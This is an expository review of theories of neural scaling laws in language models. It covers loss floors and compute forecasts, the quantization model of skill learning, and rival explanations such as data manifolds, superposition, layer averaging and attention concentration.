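When loss follows a power law plus a constant floor E, the compute needed to reach a loss L is proportional to (L − E)^(−1/κ), where κ is the power law's exponent. This compute grows without limit as L approaches E. The loss curve also bends on logarithmic axes, even when the reducible part, L − E, keeps falling with the same exponent. Barkeshli and colleagues make this point about language models in general and say that a correct fit should be curved. A floor would produce this bend, so the bend isn't evidence that models learn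 less efficiently at larger scales.

A real slowdown would show up as a bend in the curve that remained after subtracting the floor. This is hard to check because it requires a very accurate estimate of the floor. If the estimate is too low, some irreducible loss is counted as reducible, and the curve seems to level off. If it is too high, progress seems to speed up. The published and corrected floors differ by 0.12 nats, about as much as a hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss. The Chinchilla runs are therefore consistent with either a small slowdown or none.

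Part of this dispute is about what "diminishing returns" means. *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, a blog post, observes that the returns to scaling have always diminished, and argues that people who use the phrase mean results worse than the known power laws predict. In this sense, neither a small exponent nor a curve that bends toward its floor counts as diminishing returns. Ord uses the phrase in its ordinary economic sense, in which a steady power law has sharply diminishing returns from the start.

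### Headroom, efficiency and convergence

Ord says the scaling laws impressed AI developers because there was so much room to spend more. A system might need thousands of times the compute of the largest experiment to date, but a large company could still afford it, and the possible benefits were enormous. He doesn't conclude that scaling has failed, because he accepts that progress per year can be impressive even when progress per unit of compute is poor.

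Ord's figures illustrate the difference between these two measures. He cites estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, that training compute grew fourfold a year while better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three each year, so effective compute grew 12-fold a year. At that pace, a developer would halve the reducible loss in less than two years, and even a million-fold increase in effective compute would take less than six. Ord stresses that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for each step by a constant factor without changing how steeply it rises from one step to the next. He also says inputs can't grow exponentially forever.

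Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, builds a model around such efficiency gains. He distinguishes "logical compute", the amount of calculation that the model's design calls for, from the energy it takes to do it. Better chips, lower-precision arithmetic and better software supply more logical compute for the same energy, so they make it cheaper to move along the curve while its shape stays the same. If a developer spends a constant amount of energy each year and efficiency doubles g times a year, the reducible loss after t years, as a share of its starting value, is

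X(t) = (1 + (2^(gt) − 1)/(g ln 2))^−κ

Lu's illustration starts from a model trained with one year's energy and uses κ = 0.063. If efficiency doubles every two years, the equation implies that halving the reducible loss takes 29 years. But the equation describes loss above the floor, and 0.063 is close to the exponents that researchers obtained without a floor. With κ = 0.178, halving the reducible loss takes about 8 years at the same rate of efficiency gains and 48 years without any gains, so Lu's main point also holds for the larger exponent.

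An earlier version of the argument shows that leaving out the loss floor can badly distort a forecast. *The Race to Efficiency* (Lu, 2025) set a target loss of 0.68 nats per token and estimated that reaching it without efficiency gains would take about 3,000 times the current processors or training time. That target is less than half the floor in either Chinchilla fit, so no increase in compute would be enough to reach it on such text. Lu also equated 0.68 nats with guessing half the tokens correctly, but in guessing experiments by Shlegeris and colleagues, GPT-3 already guessed slightly more than half correctly with a much higher loss.

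Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, accept the floor but conclude from it that developers with little money will catch up. They model loss as L(C) = 1.7 + 1,070 × C^−0.155, where C is compute in operations, and compare two developers who start with $1,000 each. For both, hardware improves by a factor of 1.4 a year and algorithms by 2.8, but one also multiplies its spending by about 3.6 every year. The richer developer's advantage grows to 0.20 nats after a little over three years, then shrinks to 0.09 nats after ten. By then the richer developer has removed most of its model's reducible loss, so more compute can lower the loss only slightly.

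The advantage stops growing sooner when the exponent is higher. With an exponent of 0.057, close to Kaplan's, Gundlach and colleagues find that it keeps growing for about ten years. The correction that makes scaling look more efficient therefore also implies that less improvement remains to be gained from scaling, at least on a fixed collection of text.

Their evidence that abilities converge along with loss is mixed. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, cheap commercial models have been closing the gap with the best ones. But when they compared open models by number of parameters, the gap seemed to stay the same or widen, and they call those data inconclusive. They also expect the argument to weaken when developers train models by reinforcement learning or on model-written text, because such models no longer approach a fixed distribution of human text.

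### How much a nat is worth

All these arguments are about how much loss a given amount of compute removes. Whether the reduction justifies the compute also depends on how useful it is, which a scaling exponent doesn't measure. Coveney and Succi come close to saying so themselves. They call loss a "pseudo-metric" because a wrong guess about the next word often does no harm, and they warn that falling loss isn't necessarily a sign of success. Their reasoning also implies that scaling hasn't necessarily failed when loss falls slowly.

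Ord allows that a model's value could rise much faster than its technical quality, in which case returns could be good even though the loss falls slowly. The Chinchilla exponents imply that value would grow in proportion to compute only if each halving of the reducible loss made a model 49 to 88 times as valuable.

OpenAI has published charts in which its compute and revenue both roughly tripled each year. Ord thinks growing revenue more likely paid for the compute than resulted from it, so the charts may not show that value keeps pace with compute. He would not expect ten times the compute in one year to bring ten times the revenue. Total revenue also depends on prices, competitors and the number of customers, so it is a poor measure of what an individual reduction in loss was worth.

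The fall of 0.12 nats in the hundredfold example is easy to detect statistically. By an idealised formula that Gundlach and colleagues use, an observer who could see two models' probabilities would need only about 22 tokens of text, on average, to tell which predicts better, with a 5 percent chance of error. The formula doesn't show whether a user would care, because the gain could be slight on every token or large on a few. Raising the probability of the correct token from 1 percent to near certainty on one token in 37 would produce the same 0.12 nats. If those tokens belonged to answers to calculations or lines of code that smaller models got wrong, the larger model would be far more useful.

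## The theory that models learn many small skills in order of frequency

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that loss falls mainly through large improvements on a few tokens at a time. Their theory treats a language model as a collection of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, each of which the model either has or lacks. Scaling up adds more of them, starting with those that help prediction most often. The average loss falls smoothly because each new skill affects only a small share of the text.

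If the theory is right, a model can learn many new skills while its loss falls only slightly. The theory doesn't predict whether those skills will be useful.

### Three hypotheses

Michaud and colleagues call the units quanta, after Max Planck's assumption that energy comes in discrete amounts. A quantum might retrieve a fact or carry out an algorithm. To continue the text "2534 + 7261 =", for example, a model must be able to add, because memorising the sums of all large numbers would be too inefficient.

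The theory has three hypotheses:

1. Predicting text breaks down into a list of quanta, and a model's loss depends only on which of them it has learned.
2. Some quanta lower the loss more than others, and a well-trained model learns them in that order, so scaling up just takes it further down the list.
3. The frequencies with which text calls on the quanta follow a power law.

### From skill frequencies to a loss curve

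Number the quanta from the most to the least frequently used. The probability that a random prediction uses quantum k is

pₖ = k^−(1+α) / ζ(1+α)

Here ζ(1+α) is the sum of k^−(1+α) over all k, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the simplest version, every prediction depends on exactly one quantum, and learning that quantum lowers the loss on those predictions by a fixed amount Δ. A model that has learned the first n quanta still loses an extra Δ on every prediction that needs one of the others, so its reducible loss is

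Lₙ − E = Δ × (pₙ₊₁ + pₙ₊₂ + …) ≈ Δ × n^−α / (α ζ(1+α))

The approximation replaces the sum with an integral. The reducible loss is therefore a power law in the number of quanta, with exponent α.

Michaud and colleagues assume that each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, c. A network with N parameters can then hold N/c quanta, and its reducible loss falls as N^−α.

The theory assumes that a model must see τ examples of a quantum to learn it. Among D training examples, about D × pₖ use quantum k, so the last quantum the model learns is quantum n, where D × pₙ = τ. Solving for n gives n ∝ (D/τ)^(1/(1+α)), and the reducible loss falls as D^(−α/(1+α)). The loss falls with the same exponent as training steps increase if the number of steps needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency.

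In the notation of the Chinchilla formula, the theory predicts

β = α/(1+α)

The exponent for text is always smaller than the exponent for parameters. Learning ten times as many quanta takes ten times the parameters but more than ten times the text, because the new quanta are rarer.

The published Chinchilla fit has α = 0.34, from which the theory predicts β = 0.25, near the fitted 0.28. Michaud and colleagues compared exponents from many scaling studies and found them too messy to support or contradict the theory. Besiroglu and colleagues later corrected the Chinchilla fit, which made the match worse. With their α of 0.348, the theory predicts a β of 0.26, but they found 0.366, which is larger than α.

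The loss saved can differ between quanta. If a model that lacks a quantum can only guess the token from its overall frequency, its loss on that token is −ln pₖ, so learning a rarer quantum saves more loss each time it applies. Michaud and colleagues show that the loss curve is still close to a power law, with a small logarithmic correction.

### A long tail of skills

If α = 0.1, learning ten times as many quanta cuts the reducible loss by about 21 percent (10^−0.1 ≈ 0.79). Halving the reducible loss takes about 1,000 times as many quanta (2¹⁰). Succi and colleagues applied the same arithmetic to resources, which made scaling look very inefficient. Here, the thousandfold increase is also in the number of things the model knows or can do.

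With this exponent, the most common quantum applies to about 9 percent of predictions, the thousandth to one in 21,000 and the millionth to one in 42 million. If learning a quantum saved 2 nats wherever it applied, learning the thousandth would lower the average loss by about 0.0001 nats, too little to see on a loss curve. Yet a model that had learned a million quanta would still lack the ones needed for 24 percent of predictions. A small exponent can therefore mean a long tail of skills that each lower the loss very little.

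The size of the tail of unlearned skills depends heavily on the exponent α. At α = 0.34, halving the reducible loss takes only about eight times as many quanta. After the first thousand quanta, 8 percent of predictions would still need a quantum the model lacked, compared with 47 percent at α = 0.1. The theory describes reducible loss, for which the Chinchilla fits give an exponent of about 0.34 or 0.35. Exponents of 0.1 or less come mostly from fits that don't include a floor for irreducible loss. Including the floor therefore makes scaling look more efficient and the tail thinner.

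The theory also explains why some test scores jump while others rise gradually. A score should jump if the test depends on one quantum, or on several that are close together in the list, and rise gradually if the relevant quanta are spread out. Michaud and colleagues suggest that one could forecast when a model will learn a capability by estimating how often it would help to predict the training text. Such a forecast would require knowing what the quanta are.

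### A test on artificial tasks

Michaud and colleagues first tested the mechanism on data they built to satisfy their hypotheses. Each input was a string of 600 bits. Exactly one of the first 500 bits was on, and its position specified which of 500 tasks to do. Each task had its own set of three positions among the other 100 bits, and the network had to compute the parity of the bits there, meaning whether the number of ones was odd or even. Knowing two of the three bits doesn't help, because the third is random and decides the answer, so a network has to find the whole set before it can beat guessing.

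The tasks' frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4. The researchers trained small networks with 10 to 500 neurons in a single hidden layer, and varied the training set from 10,000 to 5 million examples. The loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped. The networks learned the tasks roughly in order of frequency, and the average loss over all 500 tasks fell smoothly, close to a power law.

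The exponents didn't match the theory exactly. The predicted exponent for training steps was 0.29, but the measured one was about 0.45, because the networks learned rare tasks faster than expected. The time to learn a task scaled as its frequency to the power −0.81 instead of the expected −1. The exponent for parameters was too low when α was small and too high when α was large.

The experiment shows that many sudden gains can add up to a smooth curve, but not that language works this way, because the researchers built the separate tasks and the power law into the data.

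### Looking for skills in Pythia

Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia language models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, excluding embeddings, on about 10 million tokens of the Pile. Larger models predicted a growing share of tokens almost perfectly. The loss on some tokens dropped sharply at one model size, as the simplest version of the theory requires, but on most tokens it fell at several sizes.

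Michaud and colleagues describe this difference with two terms from genetics. A prediction is monogenic if it depends on one quantum and polygenic if it depends on many. Polygenic predictions let the theory account for gradual improvement, but they also make it harder to refute, since almost any curve could be a sum of enough small steps. The researchers acknowledge that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. Some of the sharp drops could also be noise, because there was only one training run at each size. Other theories derive power laws without assuming discrete skills.

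The researchers then tried to identify individual quanta. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted with a loss below 0.1 nats, leaving out those it could have copied from earlier in the passage. For each token, they computed the gradient, which describes how a small change to each parameter would change the loss on that token. They then grouped the tokens by how similar their gradients were, because two tokens with similar gradients probably rely on the same parts of the network.

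Many of the 400 groups had a recognisable theme. One contained different numbers that each continued a numerical sequence by the same rule. Most groups contained a single repeated token, though usually with a consistent reason for predicting it.

If the groups are quanta, their sizes should follow the power law in the third hypothesis. Pythia's loss fell with an exponent of 0.083 in parameters, so group size should fall with rank to the power −1.08. Between ranks 100 and 1,000, the measured exponent was about −1.24. Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more and call the measurement "quite imprecise". When they applied the method to a parity network with a known exponent of −1.4, it gave about −1.1.

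With an uncertainty of 0.2, we can't determine how long the tail is. Any α from 0.04 to 0.44 is possible, so halving the reducible loss could take anywhere from five to 30 million times as many quanta. The expected value is also doubtful. Barkeshli and colleagues found that including a floor nearly doubled Pythia's exponent. That would move the prediction to around −1.15, which also fits the measurement.

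The sample is also limited to tokens that a very small model already predicted almost perfectly, so the groups represent skills that models learn early. They give no direct information about the rare skills that larger models add.

### Whether the rare skills are the valuable ones

The theory ranks quanta by how much each lowers the average loss, which depends on how often it applies and how much it lowers the loss each time. It predicts that models first learn the skills most useful for prediction. Arguing that the remaining reductions in loss will be very valuable requires a further assumption, that the rare skills are the valuable ones. The last-bits claim is a strong form of this assumption, in which the skills learned last are those needed for the hardest reasoning.

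Suppose the kth quantum's value to users is proportional to k^−γ, and a model goes from having learned a thousand quanta to a million. At α = 0.1, this increase roughly halves the model's reducible loss.

| Value of the kth quantum | Effect on total value |
|---|---|
| Every quantum worth the same (γ = 0) | 1,000 times as much |
| Value falls slowly with rank (γ = 0.5) | about 32 times as much |
| Value proportional to frequency in text (γ = 1.1) | about 1.4 times as much |

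As the model learns more quanta, total value grows without limit if γ is below 1 and approaches a ceiling if γ is above 1. The experiments with parity tasks and Pythia don't measure γ.

The premise would be true if people needed rare skills much more often than ordinary text does. Few web pages show someone debugging a large, unfamiliar program, but many companies would pay for that ability. The premise could also be true of a general skill that seldom helps with prediction because the text gives easier clues. A reader of a detective story might deduce who the murderer is, but a model can often do without this deduction because the story eventually names him. A rare skill would also be valuable if it were the last missing part of a job that a model could otherwise do.

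The premise would be false if the tail consisted mainly of isolated facts, unusual names and the formatting habits of particular websites. A model that learned the birthplaces of another thousand minor footballers would gain a thousand quanta, but few users would notice. The premise would also be false if the skills people need were common enough in text for models to learn them early.

Some rare tokens don't reflect a learnable skill. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 small with extra weight on high-loss tokens, hoping it would learn rare skills faster. The extra weight helped most when they applied it for only the first 2,000 of 10,000 training steps. Applying it for longer reduced the benefit and could slow training. They attribute this to some high-loss tokens being noise, which the model can never learn to predict, and note that neither frequency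 nor loss can distinguish these tokens from ones that reflect rare but useful skills.

Developers can also change how rare a skill is, because they choose the training text. If a model needs a fixed number of examples to learn a skill, making the skill a hundred times more common in the text means the model needs only a hundredth as much text to learn it. A developer who knew which rare skills were valuable could therefore add text that uses them, such as code or mathematics, instead of relying on larger training runs. The model might then learn those skills while its loss on ordinary web pages barely changed.

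### Skills that compete for training

The original theory treats quanta as independent, but Liu and colleagues found that even unrelated skills can interfere with each other during training. They trained a network on two independent parity tasks, one of which appeared a tenth as often as the other. The rarer task took only about twice as long to learn, rather than the ten times one would expect from its frequency. The network made rapid progress on it only after it had finished learning the common one, which Liu and colleagues call the Domino effect.

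They trace it to the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into changes in the parameters. With the simplest kind, a skill's progress is proportional to its gradient, so a skill that is ten times rarer takes ten times as long to learn. Many modern optimisers rescale the gradient. SignGD, an extreme example, moves every parameter by the same amount and uses the gradient only to choose the direction. While the common skill still has a large gradient, it determines nearly all the directions. Once the network has learned that skill, its gradient vanishes, and the next skill then determines the directions and is learned at full speed.

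Liu and colleagues describe this competition with an equation. Let uᵢ be the part of skill i that the network has yet to learn, starting at 1 and falling to 0. Then

duᵢ/dt = −η × pᵢuᵢ / (Σ pⱼuⱼ + w)

The product pᵢuᵢ measures the strength of the skill's gradient, η is the speed of learning and w is wasted effort. If w is zero and one skill is far more frequent than the others, the fraction stays close to 1 for that skill and close to 0 for the rest until the network has nearly mastered the frequent skill.

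The Domino model is the limiting case, in which the network learns one skill at a time and spends the same time on each. Learning n skills takes time proportional to n under this model and to n^(1+α) under Michaud and colleagues' assumption. At α = 0.34, learning the first thousand skills takes 1,000 times as long as learning the first one under the Domino model, and about 10,000 times as long under Michaud and colleagues' assumption. Rare skills may therefore need much less training than one would predict from their frequency.

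The Domino model also predicts the same exponent for training steps as for parameters. Liu and colleagues note that this prediction is closer to the corrected Chinchilla constants, whose two exponents are nearly equal. In their experiments with parity networks, the best optimiser settings gave exponents between the two theories' predictions.

The Domino model paper doesn't claim that the model fully describes scaling. The model's main assumption, that each skill is much more frequent than the next, is unlikely to hold in a long tail. At α = 0.1, for example, the thousandth skill is only about 0.1 percent more frequent than the one after it. In the paper's simulations, the strict sequence appeared only for steep frequency distributions and the first few skills.

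### Skills that depend on other skills

Some skills also build on others. Liu and colleagues trained a network on three equally frequent parity tasks. The third was the parity of all four bits used in the first two, and the network began to learn it right after mastering those two. When the researchers replaced the third task with a parity of four unrelated bits, the network learned the new task much later. In the original setup, it had evidently used the two easier skills to learn the harder one.

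A model can learn a rare skill before a more common one that depends on it. Liu and colleagues simulated a chain of three skills, each requiring the one before it, with the rarest at the start. The simulated network learned the rarest skill first and the most frequent one last. A rare prerequisite matters more than its own effect on the loss suggests, because it makes a more common skill learnable. This would make the premise about rare skills true in some cases, though it is unknown how many such prerequisites language contains.

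Later versions of the parity experiment use tasks that depend on one another. *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) names the independence of the tasks as one of the main limitations of the 2023 model. In its version, some inputs switch on two tasks at once, and the network has to find the parity of both sets of bits together. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) arranges small parity tasks in a tree and joins them with a logical operation in which order matters. The losses on separate tasks still fell in distinct steps, while their weighted average looked smooth. So the average can be smooth even when the skills aren't independent.

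### Combining skills

Understanding most passages takes several skills at once. Arora and Goyal (2023) base a different theory on this in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*. They use a well-known example: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." To work out who "they" are, a reader has to resolve a pronoun, understand "because" and know something about councils and demonstrations. A model that gives the councilmen and the demonstrators equal probability has a loss of 0.69 nats on the question of who feared violence. All of that loss is reducible, because a person is certain of the answer.

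In Arora and Goyal's theory, each passage of text requires a few randomly chosen skills, and comprehension questions test whether a model understood the passage. The model's competence in a skill is measured by how well it answers questions about passages that require that skill. Arora and Goyal assume that the average loss on these questions closely tracks the reducible loss on ordinary text. They prove that when the model makes few enough errors overall, its error rate must be low on most skills, because each passage combines skills at random.

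Their main result is that each time the loss halves, the same guarantee holds for combinations of twice as many skills. Suppose a model makes mistakes on 10 percent of passages, and scaling halves this to 5 percent. If we join the passages into random pairs, at most 10 percent of the pairs contain a mistake. Each pair requires twice as many skills as a single passage, so the guarantee for pairs of skills is now as good as the earlier guarantee for single skills. Halving the loss again extends the guarantee to groups of four skills.

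Arora and Goyal estimate that increasing both parameters and training text tenfold roughly halves the reducible loss. Three such steps would take a model from using single skills to combining eight. They imagine a language with 10,000 skills and a model trained on 10 trillion tokens. There are about 10³² ways to choose eight skills in order, so the model could have seen only a tiny fraction of them in training and must be able to handle new combinations.

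In this theory, each halving of the reducible loss makes common skills more useful because the model can rely on more of them at once. Rare skills don't have to be especially valuable for this to happen. But each halving still takes a lot of compute.

The proof also forms its combinations by joining separate passages, so a model could meet the guarantee by using one skill in one paragraph and another in the next. Solving a single problem that requires both skills to interact may be harder. In addition, the ability to handle new combinations follows from the assumptions, not from an account of how models learn. If unseen text is full of new combinations, a model can reach a low loss on it only by handling most of them. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) adds advanced skills with prerequisites to the framework. In that version, a model learns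 to combine skills only after training on enough texts in which pairs of them occur together.

Arora and Goyal's theory guarantees competence only on text like the training data, and even there some skills and combinations of skills may remain unlearned. They also treat the corpus as a set of clusters, such as news, science and code, whose losses add up to the total loss. The theory can't predict how fast the loss falls within each cluster, so a given fall in total loss could come with a large gain in programming or almost none.

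## Testing the skill theory against rival explanations

A smooth loss curve is weak evidence that a model learns discrete skills. Michaud and colleagues showed that skills with power-law frequencies would produce such a curve, but so would other mechanisms, some of which involve no discrete skills. Depending on the mechanism, a small fall in loss could reflect a few new abilities or a slight improvement in nearly everything the model could already do.

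### Random walks on a graph

Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether a power law in the loss must come from a power law in the data. They built a random graph of 8,192 nodes and 53,292 edges, in which every pair of nodes had the same chance of sharing an edge. A walker repeatedly moves to one of the current node's neighbours, chosen with equal probability, and the list of visited nodes serves as the text. Nodes have 13 neighbours on average and few have many more or fewer, so no node is much more common in the text than the rest.

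Two-layer transformers learned to predict the walker's next node. Their loss fell toward its floor as a power law, with average exponents of 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for training tokens. Exponential curves fitted worse, with a mean squared error about 7 times as large for parameters and 24 times for training tokens.

The simplest version of the skill theory gives the wrong curve here. If knowing one node's neighbours is one quantum, all the quanta are about equally frequent. A network given more text would therefore learn them at about the same point, and its loss would drop steeply. As parameters increased, each new quantum would lower the loss by the same amount, so the loss would fall in a straight line until the network held them all.

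Sampling error explains part of what happened instead. Estimating probabilities by counting how often each node followed each other node gives an excess loss proportional to 1/D, where D is the number of tokens, because larger counts give more accurate probabilities. This is a power law with an exponent of 1, and it requires no ranking of skills. The transformers improved somewhat more slowly than this.

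So a power law in loss doesn't by itself show that skill frequencies follow one. The skill theory could still be right about language, which does have long-tailed frequencies and much smaller exponents. Barkeshli and colleagues approached real language in steps, starting with a bigram model, which picks each token based only on the one before it, using probabilities counted from web text. They then used text generated by small transformers, and finally the web text itself.

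| Training text | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Random walks, 8,192 nodes | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Bigram text | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Web text | 0.50 | 0.41 |

Bigram text has the uneven word frequencies of real language, yet its exponent for parameters is almost the same as the random graph's. That exponent fell by almost half only when tokens depended on more than the previous token. This suggests that structure across several tokens raises the number of parameters needed to model language more than uneven word frequencies do. The exponent for training tokens did fall with bigram text, so word frequencies may matter more for data than for parameters.

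The comparison is rough. Bigram text also has six times as many distinct tokens as the graph has nodes, and a graph of about 1,000 nodes gave a parameter exponent of only 0.67. The fitted exponents changed with the range of runs included.

Barkeshli and colleagues raise the possibility that small models do worse because ordinary training fails to find their best parameters, not because they lack room for what they need to learn. If so, this would weaken any explanation based on data alone. The power law in parameters might disappear if each model size were trained with the best method for that size.

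### Finer distinctions between similar contexts

Sharma and Kaplan proposed a geometric explanation. They treat each context as a point in a space where similar contexts are close together. They assume that these points lie on a smooth surface with d dimensions, called a manifold, and that the right prediction varies gradually across it. A network with N parameters can divide the surface into roughly N patches, each with a width proportional to N^(−1/d). If the network's prediction changes linearly within a patch, its error is proportional to the square of the width. The reducible loss is proportional to the square of the error, so it falls as N^(−4/d).

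Progress is slower when the surface has more dimensions, because covering it with smaller patches then takes many more patches. The Chinchilla exponent of about 0.35 would imply a surface with 11 or 12 dimensions, while Kaplan's 0.076 would imply 53. An independent measurement of the number of dimensions, d, could test the theory, but only after researchers settle which exponent to use.

On this account, a larger model distinguishes more finely between similar contexts across the whole manifold, and no particular skill is learned late. Barkeshli and colleagues point out that separate nodes on a random graph have no obvious manifold, so the random-walk result is a problem for the claim that power laws always arise this way.

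The geometric account and the skill theory may also describe different kinds of data. *Neural scaling laws rooted in the data distribution* derives both from percolation theory, which studies when randomly linked points join into large clusters. In its model, a dataset consists either of one dominant manifold or of many separate clusters whose sizes follow a power law. In the second case, learning the clusters one after another corresponds to learning quanta. The model alone doesn't establish which kind of dataset natural language is.

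### Learning to use more distant text

Cagnetta and colleagues derive the exponent for training text from two properties of the text. The first is how quickly next-token uncertainty falls as the context grows, described by an exponent g of 0.325 for the simple generated stories and 0.265 for Wikipedia. The second is how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them. It falls as n^(−b), where b is 0.88 for the stories and 0.94 for Wikipedia.

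A model can learn from a distant token only if its correlation with the next token stands out from chance. In a sample of D tokens, chance correlations have a size of about D^(−1/2). Setting the two equal gives the largest usable distance, n*, and with it the loss:

n* ∝ D^(1/(2b))

L − E ∝ (n*)^(−g) = D^(−g/(2b))

Doubling the usable distance takes about 3.4 times as much text for the stories and 3.7 times as much for Wikipedia. The predicted loss exponents are 0.185 for the stories and 0.141 for Wikipedia. Cagnetta and colleagues trained two transformer designs on samples of different sizes, and the measured exponents matched the predictions within their uncertainty over most of the range. When they rescaled the loss curves for different context lengths by the same two exponents, the curves also fell close to a single curve.

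This is strong evidence for the theory, because no parameter was adjusted to match the scaling curve. The theory still depends partly on trained models, since g comes from their losses at different context lengths, but several unrelated model designs gave nearly the same value of g. The main limitation is that the usable distance in these experiments reached only a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences, while developers now train on trillions of tokens with contexts of 100,000 tokens or more.

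On this account, models learn the skills that need distant text late. In Cagnetta and colleagues' experiments, the loss at short contexts did settle first as the training text grew. This order differs from the skill theory's, since a model could learn a rare local pattern before a common one that spans several pages. This account doesn't require progress at each distance to be gradual, so it is compatible with discrete skills.

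### Features that share dimensions

Other explanations place the bottleneck inside the network. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers whose length is the network's width. Language has many more features worth representing than the list has entries, so the features have to overlap, which is called superposition. Liu, Liu and Gore argue in *Superposition yields robust neural scaling* that interference between overlapping features can cause the power law.

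Two random directions in a space of m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so doubling the width halves the interference. If loss is proportional to interference, it is inversely proportional to width. Cagnetta and colleagues note that this can happen even when the features have no power-law structure.

A wider network then improves mainly because its existing features interfere with each other less often. A user could still see this as a new ability if interference had previously spoiled the answer, but the network need not have acquired a missing skill at any point.

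### Layers that average out their errors

A transformer processes each token through a stack of layers. In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) found little sign that deeper networks reason in more steps for most tokens. They asked whether layers build increasingly abstract concepts, follow a smooth path in small steps, or act like a group of similar estimators whose errors partly cancel.

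In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the middle layers all rotated the numbers representing a token by small, similar amounts for 99.6 percent of tokens. The few tokens that stopped changing early were mostly the first tokens of documents. This counts against the idea that layers build up abstractions, because easy tokens should then have needed fewer layers. Deeper Pythia models also made smaller changes at each middle layer, instead of repeating a shallower model's steps and adding new ones. Successive changes had little in common, which is evidence against the representation following a smooth path through the layers.

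The researchers then split the model-size term in the Chinchilla formula into separate terms for width and depth. Fitting about 200 of the Chinchilla runs gave exponents of 0.98 ± 0.08 for width and 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth. Both are compatible with 1, which the superposition account predicts for width and averaging errors would give for depth. The parameter count N grows roughly as width squared times depth, so if width and depth increase in proportion, each term falls as N^(−1/3). That is close to the usual Chinchilla exponent for parameters, as expected, because the fits use the same runs.

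If most extra layers only average out errors, a lower loss from a deeper model isn't evidence of deeper reasoning. But the measurements describe the average token, and a small share of tokens could depend on many successive steps without changing that average much. The first and last layers also behaved differently from the rest, and the depth exponent, with its uncertainty of 0.3, could also fit other mechanisms.

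### Attention and close calls

*Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore, 2026) traces the gains from longer training to attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from earlier tokens. An attention head scores each earlier token, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. One token gets nearly all the weight only if its score is far above the others.

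Let s be the typical size of the scores. When s is large, the head selects the right token except in close calls, where the two best candidates are nearly tied. The share of cases that are still too close is proportional to 1/s, and so is the loss they cause. Training raises s at a rate proportional to the slope of the loss, which is 1/s². Hence

ds/dt ∝ 1/s², so s ∝ t^(1/3) and L − E ∝ t^(−1/3)

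Here t is training time, measured as the sum of the step sizes. In a small artificial network with two softmax functions, the loss followed this law whenever at least one softmax had to concentrate its weights, but it could fall much faster when neither did. In Pythia models, the scores of some attention heads grew with an exponent near one third late in training, but the scores of the final softmax, which produces the token probabilities, did not.

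The exponents for the amount of training text in the two Chinchilla fits, 0.28 and 0.366, lie on either side of one third. Barkeshli and colleagues found a higher exponent, 0.41, for web text, though their networks had only two layers and a context of 50 tokens. The attention account predicts the same exponent for any sufficiently varied data, while Cagnetta and colleagues predict one that depends on the text. Their results on two corpora don't show which account is right, because the predicted exponents, 0.185 and 0.141, are close together relative to their errors, and the curves they compared show total loss, with no floor subtracted.

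### Breakthroughs hidden in the average

All of these rival explanations allow for sudden learning, and researchers have observed it during training. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* describes several cases. Kangaslahti and colleagues divided a language model's loss among groups of examples and found breakthroughs that were hidden in the average. Other researchers found that attention heads that continue repeated patterns appeared at the same time as a jump in the model's ability to learn from its context. Researchers have also seen attention to grammatical structure emerge during a brief fall in loss.

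The same work showed that average loss can fall much more slowly than loss on individual tasks. On 64 parity tasks with different frequencies, the fall in average loss took 22.6 times as long as the typical fall on one task. The model learned more frequent tasks earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time. When a task needed two components, its loss dropped once for each, with a plateau between the two drops.

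These jumps support discrete learning more directly than the shape of the total loss does, but they don't show what the discrete units are. The paper acknowledges that a sudden gain on a task might come from a single reusable computation or from several partial ones that appear at the same time. Its own evidence comes from the parity tasks and a small transformer that learned to write numbers as English words. The cases from language models show that some abilities appear suddenly, but they don't show that such events account for most of the fall in loss.

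The paper also revises the predicted order in which a network learns skills. The time needed to learn a skill is proportional to its difficulty, given what the network already knows, divided by its frequency. Michaud's own later work also treats skills as building on one another, with broad training supplying the prerequisites for a narrow skill.

Such a hierarchy could explain the long tail that the original theory assumed. Suppose that each level of a tree has ten times as many skills as the level above it, and that each skill is used about 22 times less often than one on the level above. Ranking all the skills by frequency then gives a power law with α of about 0.34, near the Chinchilla value. The paper's example of a specialised skill far down the tree is debugging an error in a loop. The calculation makes the skill theory's third hypothesis more plausible, but it doesn't show that language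 has those proportions.

### Which improvements come late

The accounts make different predictions about the last improvements a model gains from scale. Several of the papers behind them don't discuss skills, so some entries in the last column are inferences from the mechanism.

| Account | Predicted exponent | What comes late |
|---|---|---|
| Independent quanta | α for parameters, set by skill frequencies | Rarely used skills |
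| Quanta in a hierarchy | Set by how fast skills multiply and become rarer | Skills that are rare, difficult or missing a prerequisite |
| Data manifold | 4/d for parameters | Finer distinctions between similar contexts |
| Text statistics | g/(2b) for training tokens | Use of more distant text |
| Superposition | 1 for width | Less interference, with no particular skill last |
| Similar layers | About 1 for depth | Smaller errors on most tokens |
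| Attention | 1/3 for training time | Close calls about which earlier token matters |

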